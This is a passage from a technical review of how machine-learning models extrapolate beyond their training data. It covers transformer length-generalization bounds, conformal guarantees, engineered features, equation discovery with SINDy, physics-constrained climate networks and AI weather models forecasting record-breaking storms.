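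The impossibility result applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except in attention, the step that combines information from different positions. If they also round inside attention, as real hardware does, there is a computable bound on the string length a learner needs, but it is exponential in the size of the model. Some transformers do require strings of exponential length. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. If p is 20, a learner needs a string of more than a million symbols to distinguish this transformer from one that rejects everything.

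| Type of function | Training length that is enough | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Context-free grammars | No computable bound | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP of the simple form above | Proportional to T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Two-layer C-RASP in general | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
| Transformers that round everywhere | Exponential in the model's size | Yang and colleagues |

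### Fewer strings, or longer ones

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that exponentially many training strings are enough for transformers that round everywhere, even though the sufficient length is exponential. Training on every string up to that length would take doubly exponentially many. The proof uses an equivalent fragment of C-RASP and shows that any two different programs in it disagree on some string with a short description, such as "a, repeated 1,000,000 times". The length of the description grows only like a power of the programs' size, so there are at most exponentially many such strings to train on.

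Transformers consistently fail to extrapolate when deciding whether a string has an even number of a's, a task C-RASP cannot express. If the task also requires at most k a's, C-RASP can express it, so the theory predicts success, but experiments find failure even for k = 50. The new bound could plausibly explain this. It allows for a number of training strings that grows exponentially with k on this task, but only as a power of k on the simpler task of checking whether there are more than k a's, where transformers did much better in the paper's experiments. However, both figures are upper limits, so they don't prove that the harder task needs exponentially many strings.

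Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how to divide a limited amount of training data between more strings and longer ones. They compare the trained transformer with a target transformer using an automaton that tracks whether the two have disagreed yet. The automaton can stay in a state, but once it leaves, it can never return. If C is an upper limit on the number of times it can change state, two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C symbols agree on every string.

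A random string of length C rarely shows all of the automaton's behavior, because the automaton might stay in the same state for a long time. If the alphabet has s symbols, each new symbol triggers a move with probability at least 1/s until no moves remain. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. For N random training strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on strings of any greater maximum length is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by N × a(K). The constant depends on the sizes of the two transformers.

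For an alphabet of two symbols and C = 20, the formula gives the following requirements.

| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Training strings needed, relative to very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 1,048,576 times as many |
| 30 | 0.049 | 20 times as many |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 times as many |
| 60 | 0.997 | About the same number |

Doubling the string length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of almost 600,000, while increasing it from 40 to 60 helps little. In an experiment that tested transformers on strings five times as long as those in training, training on longer strings also often worked better than training on more short strings with the same total number of symbols.

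These numbers are for a very small C. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C. One grows exponentially with the size of each attention head, and the other with the number of layers and the size of the alphabet. For a large language model, both give lengths far beyond any existing text. These lengths are upper limits and may be much longer than necessary, but nobody could use them to certify such a model.

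All these results assume that the learner finds a function that fits the data exactly, and most also assume that it receives every string up to the required length. They do not model gradient descent. Yang and colleagues report that transformers in earlier experiments extrapolated from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but always got worse once the strings were long enough. According to the theory, one possible reason is that the training strings were too short to identify the function. The training method could also be at fault, and we cannot tell from the theorems which explanation is correct.

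### Statistical guarantees in place of proofs

When a full check is impractical, a modeler can settle for a property that holds for most new inputs. In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) propose a way to do this for a model f that the user can't retrain. They put a band around its predictions, from f(x) − λ to f(x) + λ, and make λ just large enough for the band to pass a test of the property for most inputs.

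For monotonicity, the test could compare the prediction at one input with the prediction at another where the chosen feature is larger. The loss at an input is 0 if some value inside the band would pass the test, and 1 if none would. The user computes this loss on n examples that played no part in training, called calibration data, and chooses the smallest λ for which

(number of failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

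where α is the acceptable failure rate. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the band may fail on at most 4 of them.

This works because a new example from the same source is equally likely to take any place among the 100 examples. If the band were fitted to all 100 and allowed 5 failures, the new example would be among the failures at most 5% of the time. Fitting the band to only the 99 calibration examples, with at most 4 failures, makes it at least as wide, so the average failure rate on new inputs, over repeated draws of the calibration data, is at most α. This requires no assumption about the model or the shape of the data.

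Overman and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that with probability at least 1 − α, the band contains a function that would have the property after changing its values on at most a share α of inputs. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a failure rate that averages 5% over calibration sets can still exceed 5% for half of them. For example, it could be 4% for half the sets and 6% for the other half.

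A function can also pass a test at most inputs and still be far from having the property. Suppose the predictions at 1,000 inputs, in increasing order of input, are 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on up to 1,000, 999. A test that compares two random inputs passes 99.9% of the time, so it would almost always accept a band of zero width. But half of the predictions would have to change to make the function monotonic.

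Even the average guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that reordering all the examples would not change their joint probability. Independent examples from the same source meet this condition, but inputs outside the training support generally don't.

Suppose a model of the spring predicts that its extension grows by 2 millimeters per newton up to 10 newtons, then shrinks by 1 millimeter per newton. If the calibration forces run from 0 to 10 newtons, every comparison passes and the method sets λ = 0. Between 10 and 20 newtons, every comparison of two different forces fails. If 30% of new inputs come from that range and the rest resemble the calibration data, the actual failure rate can be as high as 0.7 × 5% + 30%, or 33.5%, when the promised rate is 5%. Calibration data from the new range would restore the guarantee, but collecting it would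 require the measurements that extrapolation is meant to replace.

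## Controlled experiments on known functions and scientific data

Researchers who generate data from a formula, or hold back part of a real dataset, can directly measure a model's error outside the training support. This lets them test whether a correct assumption still leads to accurate predictions after ordinary training on a limited number of examples. Aguilar and colleagues ran an unusually broad set of such experiments, varying the type of model, its inputs and the transformation of its outputs.

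### The sine on a circle

They trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on 128 exact values of sin(x) between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. One copy received x and another received the pair (sin x, cos x). They repeated this with TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts from tabular data without changing its weights, and with TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model. The errors below are percentages of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 100%.

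| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | Earlier values only | – | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | Earlier values, sin x, cos x | – | 1.0% |

As x increases, the point (cos x, sin x) moves around a circle and returns to its start every 2π. The input x = 4 therefore gives the same point as 4 − 2π, or about −2.28, which is inside the window. Because every test input gives the network a pair of numbers like those in its training data, the network only has to interpolate on the circle rather than extrapolate along the line.

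The new inputs, sin x and cos x, also impose a hard constraint, because any function of them repeats every 2π. This constraint would be false for data from the polynomial T. A formula built from sin x and cos x fitted T on the window with a relative squared error of 0.000003, but its error outside the window was 0.998. TimesFM has a similar bias from its pretraining. Given values of T, it produced a forecast that was within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% away from T.

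The sine is an easy target here because one of the inputs already equals it. A harder test used sin(x)cos(2x), with the sines and cosines of x and 2x as inputs. This function equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2, and no weighted sum of the four inputs produces sin 3x. Outside the window, a linear fit had an error of about 82%, compared with 2.5% for a network, which can combine its inputs nonlinearly.

### A correct transformation with the wrong model

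The next experiment compared x² with 4^(x−1). The two functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ little between those points (2.25 and 2 at x = 1.5), but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The models learned from 150 measurements between x = 1 and x = 2, with random errors of standard deviation 0.2, and then predicted values from x = 2 to x = 10.

The logarithm of x² is 2 log x, which is linear in log x, while the logarithm of 4^(x−1) is linear in x. A modeler who believes in a power law should therefore predict log y from log x. When the data came from x², the errors outside the window were as follows.

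| Model | Predicting log y from log x (correct) | Predicting log y from x (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 3.2% | Above 9,999% |
| Network | 83.3% | 78.5% |
| TabPFN | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| TimesFM | 28.3% | Above 9,999% |

The correct transformation was enough only for the linear fit. Unlike a periodic transformation, the logarithm leaves test inputs outside the training range, with log x running from 0 to 0.69 in training and reaching 2.30 in the test. The linear fit continues in a straight line, which is correct for this function. The tanh network must eventually level off, and TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of outputs it had seen.

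The error for the exponential function was 12.8% even with the correct transformation and a linear fit, because a small mistake in the slope of log y grows exponentially when the prediction is converted back to y.

The wrong transformation fit the training data worse. When the true function was x², the linear fit's error inside the window was 1.0% with the correct transformation and 3.2% with the wrong one. According to the formula for choosing between two candidates, 150 measurements are almost always enough to tell these two functions apart, so a careful modeler who considered both could have avoided the worst errors.

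### Chemical reactions and planetary orbits

Aguilar and colleagues then turned to scientific problems. In a simulated chemical reaction, the amount x₁ of one substance changes at the rate

F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂

where F is a constant inflow, B sets the outflow and R sets how fast the substance reacts with a second one. The training amounts were between 0.4 and 1.2, and the test covered the rest of the range from 0 to 2. A linear fit that received x₁ and the product x₁x₂ recovered all three constants and made no measurable error. A network with the same inputs had an error of 16.9% outside the training range, and one that received only the raw amounts had an error of 24.4%.

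The planetary data came from a NASA catalog of planets around other stars. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its distance a from a star of mass M:

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant

The team trained the models on 1,881 planets orbiting their stars at less than half the Earth–Sun distance, and tested them on 481 planets at up to 40 times that distance from their stars. A linear fit to the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, and its error on the distant planets was 3.8%. The network's error on those planets was 60.9% with logarithms and 79.0% without them.

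Astronomers often use Kepler's law to calculate a planet's distance from its star, given the planet's period and the star's mass. Part of the agreement may therefore come from how the catalog's distances were calculated, which makes it weaker support for the method than it seems.

### DNA and hospital images

The DNA task was to decide whether a stretch of 300 bases codes for a protein. Cells read coding DNA in three-base codons, so coding regions have a pattern that repeats every three bases. They also contain few "stop" codons, which mark the end of a protein. A small transformer was trained on part of the yeast genome. The score is the probability that it ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

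| Test organism | Standard transformer | With codon and protein features |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast (a chromosome not used in training) | 0.745 | 0.962 |
| *E. coli* | 0.599 | 0.839 |
| Malaria parasite | 0.606 | 0.960 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 0.459 | 0.750 |

The biological features helped with every organism, including yeast. Part of the improvement is therefore better accuracy on familiar data, which would have been visible without testing other species, whereas in the sine task the two networks were equally good inside the window.

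In the image task, a network was trained to detect tumors in photographs of stained tissue from three hospitals. The same kind of score fell from 0.998 on images from those hospitals to 0.754 on images from a new hospital, which stains its samples differently. One remedy uses the physics of how dyes absorb light to adjust each image as if every hospital used the same stain. This made the new inputs resemble the old ones, as on the circle. The share of the new hospital's images whose average colors fell within the usual training range rose from 29% to 95%, and the score there rose to 0.984.

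However, rescaling each image's red, green and blue channels, with no knowledge of dyes, scored 0.987. Applying one fixed, random color change to every image lowered the score to 0.631. So the images needed individual color correction, but the physical model was not essential.

### When correct features are not enough

The team tested where correct features stop being sufficient by training a network on functions of several angles, giving it the sine and cosine of each angle. In every test input, each angle was a full turn beyond the training range, so these features took the same range of values in training and testing. The hardest target was the product of the sines of all the angles. In the table, a negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

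| Angles | Training examples | R² inside the range | R² outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 6,561 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Aguilar and colleagues estimate that this target needs about 4ᵈ examples for d angles, although the fit was still mediocre with exactly that many. Simpler targets needed fewer examples. With four angles and 256 examples, R² was 0.99 when the function multiplied only three sines at a time. The last two columns are nearly identical, so testing on new data from inside the training range would have been enough to detect the shortage of examples.

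A wrong frequency is harder to notice. For a function of two angles, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an average error of 0.004 inside the range, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. Outside the range, their error rose to 0.258, while the error of the correct features stayed at 0.008. A network that received the raw angles had an error of 0.554, so the slightly wrong assumption was better than none. But for a function that multiplies four angles together, a network given correct features for three angles and the raw value of the fourth had an error of 0.535, compared with 0.353 when all four were raw. Both were worse than always predicting the average, which has an error of 0.246.

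Letting a network learn the frequency didn't reliably solve the problem. In another task, the correct label at each position in a sequence depended only on its place in a repeating cycle. The team trained transformers and two other sequence architectures, Mamba and S4D, on four cycles and tested them on the next two. Every architecture had an average error of at most 0.2% when it received each position as a point on a circle with the correct period. Transformers with four adjustable frequencies could represent the correct frequency, but training often failed to find it. They labeled the training positions perfectly, but their average errors on later positions ranged from 33% to 67%.

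Measurements in a strip just past the edge of the training window can help choose between features, but the original demonstration used a strip as wide as the window. The theoretical minimum width in that example was 0.017. With a strip 0.02 wide, the method picked the best features in only 57% to 69% of trials, compared with 81% for cross-validation inside the window. With a strip 0.64 wide, about a fifth of the window's width, the method picked the best features about 99% of the time.

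### Varied building blocks and physical laws

Dakhmouche and Gorji ask why physical laws extrapolate so much better than networks. The Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, while a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. They suggest that networks lack variety because they combine many copies of one function. To measure variety, they look at the differential equations that functions satisfy. For example, the sine satisfies y″ = −y, and the exponential function satisfies y′ = y. Combining two functions that satisfy the same equation, such as the sine and cosine, adds no variety.

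Their experiments compared a small sigmoid network with a weighted sum of sigmoid networks of different depths, using four mathematical functions and a set of electricity measurements. They did not test a physical law. The table gives the average squared error outside the training range.

| Task | Standard network | Sum of different depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
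| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| Electricity, shortest test window | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| Electricity, longest test window | 12.18 | 12.04 |

The new design was better on every task except tanh, where its error was about four times as large. A standard sigmoid network already levels off as tanh does. The new network must level off too, so its good result on the sine can't continue indefinitely. Its advantage on the electricity data almost disappeared at the longest window, and the comparison did not include a simple forecast such as repeating the usual cycle.

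### Networks that learn equations

In all of Aguilar and colleagues' scientific examples, a person supplied the features. Equation learning instead tries to find the formula from the data. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) built a network from operations common in physics. Its units compute sines and cosines, multiply two values, or pass a value on unchanged. Training penalizes the size of the weights, so most shrink to zero and the few remaining connections can be read as a formula.

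*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) added division, which allows formulas such as sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1). Training starts without a penalty on the weights, then adds one that pushes many of them toward zero. In the third and last phase, the method fixes the tiny weights at exactly zero and removes the penalty, so the remaining coefficients can reach their correct values.

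Division can produce enormous outputs when the denominator is close to zero. To prevent this, training regularly samples inputs from the region where the model will have to extrapolate, and penalizes negative denominators and very large outputs there. This requires no measurements, only rough knowledge of where the model will be used.

Different penalty strengths produce different formulas, so one must be chosen. Without data from outside the training range, Sahoo and colleagues look for a formula that is both simple and accurate inside the range. They found that about 40 measurements from outside the range were enough to pick the right formula from more than a hundred, and that also favoring simplicity then made the choice worse. Counting units can be a misleading measure of simplicity, because a longer formula may be mathematically equivalent to a shorter one.

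The method recovered the true equation in many cases, but not all. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, a 2023 review, suggests using the uncertainty by keeping several plausible formulas and showing all their predictions, which split into separate branches outside the data. The branches show that the formulas disagree, but all of them may be wrong.

### Sparse equation discovery

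Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced a widely used alternative in 2016 called sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy). It looks for an equation that describes how a system changes over time, assuming that it contains only a few terms from a user-provided list called the library.

Suppose a population x grows at the rate 2x − x², and the library contains 1, x, x² and x³. SINDy estimates the growth rate at each moment from the measurements and fits it with all four terms. With noisy data, the result might be

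0.03 + 1.94x − 0.95x² − 0.01x³

With a threshold of 0.1, SINDy deletes the two terms with smaller coefficients and refits the others, which might give 2.00x − 1.00x². This equation correctly predicts that a population of 10 will shrink toward 2, even if the training data never went above 1. With a threshold of 1.5, SINDy would also delete the x² term, and the model would predict unlimited growth.

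The library of candidate terms is the main weakness. If a pendulum swings by no more than 1 radian, the force on it is proportional to sin θ, which differs from θ − θ³/6 by less than 0.01, so a library of powers of θ would fit these swings well. At 2.5 radians, however, the sine is 0.60 and the polynomial is −0.10, so the model would predict a force in the wrong direction. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) likewise reports that SINDy extrapolated well when the library contained the correct terms, and that high-degree polynomials diverged. The neural networks were unreliable outside the range of the data, so the researchers replaced them there with straight lines.

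In *AutoSINDy*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) automatically build the library of terms that SINDy selects from. A search program evolves formulas on small random samples of the data, and their method splits these formulas into terms and removes near-duplicates. They tested it on six well-known systems at eight noise levels, with 20 runs of each combination. It predicted a new trajectory with an R² above 0.99 in 89.7% of runs, while no competing method exceeded 45.0%. At the highest noise level, its success rate was 67.5%. But a new trajectory starts from a different state and may stay within the region covered by the training data, so this only partly tests extrapolation.

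### Data that never show the important term

A complete library doesn't help if the training data barely involve a term that matters later. For a spring whose force is x + x³, the cubic term contributes about 1% of the force at a stretch of 0.1, where noise can easily hide it, but 80% at a stretch of 2. *One-shot learning for the complex dynamical behaviors of weakly nonlinear forced oscillators* (2026) found this problem in simulations. Models trained on nearly linear vibrations predicted similar vibrations precisely but lacked the cubic term needed for larger ones. Training on strongly nonlinear vibrations usually gave an equation that worked across the whole range.

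More varied data can also help. *Learning effective models from network dynamics data with multiple initial conditions* (2026) reports that a version of SINDy often failed when trained on a single trajectory. The failure rate dropped sharply with a second trajectory and again with a third, but more data after that made little difference. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that short trajectories, infrequent measurements or a narrow range of starting points can lead to the wrong equation.

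Even a network designed around the laws of mechanics can miss a change in behavior. *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data* (2026) studied a particle with potential energy

(α/2)q² + (1/4)q⁴

where q is its position. When α is positive, the energy has one minimum, at q = 0. When α is negative, it has two, on either side of 0. The networks trained only on values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, where they performed very well. For α at or below 0, networks that differed only in their random starting weights made significantly different predictions, even though their training and validation errors were very similar. Noise in the training data made the predictions worse.

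### The experimenter knows the answer

Aguilar and colleagues chose logarithms for the planets because they knew Kepler's law, and a period of three for DNA because biologists had already discovered codons. Their results measure how much a correct assumption improves predictions, but not how often a scientist facing a new problem would choose the correct one.

In the planetary data, TabPFN's error on the nearby planets was 4.4% with raw inputs and 4.3% with logarithms, which would have given someone unaware of Kepler's law almost no reason to prefer either. A linear fit clearly favored logarithms, with an error of 26.0% with raw inputs and 4.2% with logarithms. A flexible model can fit the training data even with the wrong choice of inputs, so the mistake is easier to see in the error of a restrictive model.

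Knowing the answer can also affect how researchers score a method. Aguilar and colleagues propose using SINDy's error outside the training range to identify good features, which requires measurements from outside that range. They labeled 35 combinations of functions and features as correct or wrong in advance, and the errors largely agreed with the labels. But in one combination labeled wrong, sin(2x) with features built from sin x and cos x, the features can represent the function exactly. SINDy failed to find the formula and had a noticeable error, which matched the label and made the test appear to work.

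Equation searches depend less on a person's choice of formula, but the benchmarks are well suited to these searches. All six systems in the AutoSINDy tests have known equations, and the method is biased toward short formulas. A biological system might have no short equation, and these tests don't show how the method would perform on such a system.

A stricter experiment would have researchers commit to a constraint before anyone collected data outside the training range. The hospital study comes closest, because the team set the stain correction using a single training image and decided when to stop training using only the familiar hospitals. Still, the correction method dates from 2009, so researchers already knew that staining differences were a problem, and the result covers only one new hospital.

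## Tests on climate, weather and particle-detector models

Scientists know the basic laws that govern the atmosphere, but solving them in full detail takes too much computation. A typical climate model divides the air into cells 10 to 100 kilometers wide, but clouds much smaller than a cell move heat and water between layers of the atmosphere. Several teams have trained networks to predict what these clouds do, using physical laws to constrain the predictions.

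### Three kinds of physical constraint

A conservation law says that some total cannot change. Ignoring wind and evaporation, water vapor can leave a column of air only as rain. If y₁ and y₂ are the amounts that condense in the lower and upper layers and r is the rainfall, then

y₁ + y₂ − r = 0

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, turn such laws into hard constraints. The network predicts y₁ and y₂, and a fixed final layer sets r to their sum. With n independent laws and p outputs, the network predicts p − n outputs and the final layer solves for the rest. The soft version keeps all p outputs free and minimizes

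α × (average squared violation) + (1 − α) × (average squared error)

where α sets the weight of the laws.

A symmetry means that transforming the input transforms the output in a known way. If a planet's position x relative to its star rotates by 90 degrees, for example, the star's pull on it rotates by 90 degrees too. For any rotation R,

f(Rx) = R f(x)

In a model of the form f(x) = N(|x|) x, where |x| is the distance and the network N returns one number, rotating the position x always rotates the force f(x) in the same way. Measurements in a single direction therefore determine the force in every direction, but only at the distances measured. Mattheakis, Protopapas and Sondak (2019), in *Physical Symmetries Embedded in Neural Networks*, built in a simpler symmetry, f(−x) = f(x) or f(−x) = −f(x). An ordinary network fitted their data but broke the symmetry.

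The third kind of constraint is a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change. A cooling object's temperature above that of the room, u, follows u′ = −ku. A physics-informed neural network, an approach that Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis popularized in 2019, minimizes

average of (N(tᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ × average of (N′(sⱼ) + kN(sⱼ))²

The first average covers the measurements, and the second covers times sⱼ that the modeler chooses, which can be later than any measurement. This makes the equation a soft constraint.

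If the equation were true and someone could prove that the network never violates it by more than δ, there would be a guaranteed bound on the network's error. For a network that starts at the right temperature, the error at time t is at most δ(1 − e^(−kt))/k, which never exceeds δ/k. But for a quantity that grows according to u′ = ku, the bound is δ(e^(kt) − 1)/k. With k = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 1.5 at t = 5 and 220 at t = 10. Weather is closer to the second case, because small errors in the state of the atmosphere tend to grow.

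A differential equation can also become a hard constraint. Beucler and colleagues replace the rate of change with the difference between a variable's values at two successive time steps, divided by the length of the step. The final layer can then enforce the resulting equation exactly, although that equation only approximates the original.

### Why conserving energy is not enough

Their main test used a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The network received 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicted more than 200 others, including how much clouds heated and moistened each layer. The outputs had to conserve energy and water and balance the column's gains and losses of sunlight and heat radiation.

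The network with hard constraints satisfied all four laws to nearly machine precision, and its average squared error was within 3% of the unconstrained network's. The unconstrained network could violate the laws by more than a linear regression did. Such violations matter in a climate model because a small false source of energy can outweigh the effect of greenhouse gases over decades.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, then tested such networks on a simulation with a surface 4 degrees Celsius warmer. In the tropics, where conditions lay outside the support of the training data, both the networks that conserved energy and the one that did not made very large errors, such as overestimating the moistening by a factor of five.

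In the rain example, if the true values are y₁ = 3, y₂ = 2 and r = 5, a prediction of 15, 10 and 25 is five times too large but conserves water perfectly. A conservation law only requires the errors to cancel in one particular sum, so four such laws leave more than 200 outputs almost entirely unconstrained.

### Inputs that stay in range as the climate warms

One cause of the failure was that the network received specific humidity as an input, which is the mass of water vapor in each kilogram of air. At sea level, air saturates at about 14.5 grams per kilogram at 20°C and about 23.5 at 28°C, so a warmer climate produces values that a colder one never does. Relative humidity, the amount of vapor divided by the amount at saturation, stays almost entirely between 0 and 1 in any climate.

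Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced two more inputs in the same way. Their network received the buoyancy of a rising plume of air instead of temperature, and a quantity that depends mainly on wind near the surface instead of the energy carried upward by evaporation. They trained the network on an ocean-covered planet 4 degrees colder than a reference climate and tested it on one 4 degrees warmer than the reference. The table gives average squared errors.

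| Model trained in the cold climate | Cold climate, new data | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |

A network trained on the warm climate had an error of 362 there, so the new inputs removed about 97% of the extra error caused by training on the wrong climate. In the cold climate, the two networks performed almost equally well.

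The transformations were designed for changes in temperature and were less reliable for other changes. When the team trained the network on a cold planet with continents and tested it on the cold ocean planet, its error was 312 with transformed inputs and 247 with ordinary ones. In the opposite direction, transformed inputs cut the error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression with ordinary inputs had an error of 242. Adding dropout and batch normalization, two standard training techniques, to the transformed network reduced its error to 224. With ordinary inputs, the same techniques raised the error in the warm climate from 2,167 to 3,225.

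The researchers chose the transformations by ranking candidates on how well each carried over from the cold climate to the reference one, and kept the warmest climate for the final test. Someone working only from past observations would have no warmer climate to use for the ranking, though simulations could supply one. *CERA* (2025) lets a network learn a representation of the inputs instead of having a scientist choose it. The network also kept its accuracy in a warmer climate, although its performance varied with the random starting weights.

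All the errors in the table come from offline tests, in which the network received each state of the atmosphere from a reference simulation and the team checked only its immediate output. In a running climate model, each output changes the next input, so errors can build up. Other parts of the model may also need adjusting. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a learned formula in the climate model ICON-A that improved agreement with observations after researchers recalibrated it together with the existing components.

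### Hybrid models that keep a physical solver

A hybrid model gives the network a smaller job. NeuralGCM, the best-known example, calculates

change in the atmosphere = physical solver + network

NeuralGCM combines a solver, which computes the large-scale motion of the air from the equations of fluid flow, with a neural network, which supplies the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), the network learned from the difference between the solver's output and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases and takes sea temperatures as given. To keep long simulations stable, its users fix the average surface pressure, which in effect holds the total mass of the air constant.

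Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, ran NeuralGCM with the sea temperature raised everywhere by up to 4 degrees. Natural variations from year to year rarely exceed 2 degrees in most regions, so the largest increases took the model outside its training support. Its changes in average temperature and rainfall, and the main features of its lower-atmosphere circulation, were similar to those of conventional climate models. Its warming at high altitude and its stratospheric circulation differed from those of the conventional models.

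This result is better than one from 2024, when NeuralGCM's developers found that the model behaved reasonably with 1 or 2 degrees of warming but departed from physical expectations at 4. The newer experiment ran for 36 simulated years with three different starting states, and the team checked it against one-year runs with 20 starting states. Still, nobody has observed a world with seas 4 degrees warmer, so the result can only be judged against other models, which may share errors. The experiment also prescribes the ocean's warming, which fixes part of the result in advance.

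Even with the solver, individual extremes can be hard to predict. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) tested NeuralGCM on the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Forecasts made two, four and six days ahead captured the very high temperatures. A forecast made ten days ahead followed the real weather for about eight days and then missed the heatwave.

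### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5 data to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead from its current state, without a physical solver. They repeat this step to forecast days ahead. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

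The researchers prepared five versions of the training data and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in Category 5, the strongest class. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and the pressure in all 20 fell below 970 hectopascals.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
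| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All times with a tropical pressure below 988 removed, also about a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 |
| Such times removed for the Western Pacific only | Many Western Pacific storms below 970 |
| Such times removed for the North Atlantic only | Many North Atlantic storms below 970 |

When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the networks in the third row predicted that it would weaken. This failure did not show up in the usual scores, because the networks followed the storms' paths about as well as the others did and were about as accurate for weather worldwide.

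The last two rows show that the networks could apply what they had learned about strong storms in one ocean to storms in another. These networks were less accurate than those trained on the full dataset, possibly because their training data included fewer intense storms. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though many had equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs.

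Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Away from the surface, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed around the center, r is the distance from it, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on latitude. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, the networks trained on all the data violated this law about as badly as those trained without strong storms, so the violations don't explain why only the second group failed. Enforcing the law might not help either. Like conservation of water, it relates the outputs to each other without fixing their size, so a weak storm can satisfy it as well as a strong one.

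The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme because training 25 networks was expensive. But its design is unusually clear, because the networks differed only in their training data and random starting weights.

### Local records and global records

In April 2024, a storm dropped about 60 millimeters of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours. The AI weather model GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimeters five days ahead, although the area's maximum in its training data was 33 millimeters. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data that had brought as much rain or more.

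To test whether GraphCast had relied on similar storms outside Dubai, the researchers trained it further on data in which they had capped those storms' rainfall at 30 millimeters. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 millimeters, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. This is good evidence that GraphCast relied on other regions, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate from smaller storms, because the altered data trained it to predict only 30 millimeters for powerful storms. The cyclone experiment did not have this problem, because the researchers removed the strong storms without putting false ones in their place.

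GraphCast may transfer what it learns in one region to another because it applies the same weights everywhere. This resembles an approximate symmetry in which moving a storm also moves its rainfall. It can help the model forecast a storm that sets a local record, but not one stronger than every comparable storm on Earth.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the wider claim that AI models are worse than physical ones at forecasting records. They argue that earlier studies compared single forecasts that aimed at different quantities. Suppose the record is 42 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 41, which is below the record. A probabilistic model produces many forecasts, and half of them would exceed the record.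 For record heat over land, the probabilistic AI models they tested beat the main European physical model in every region and at every lead time considered.

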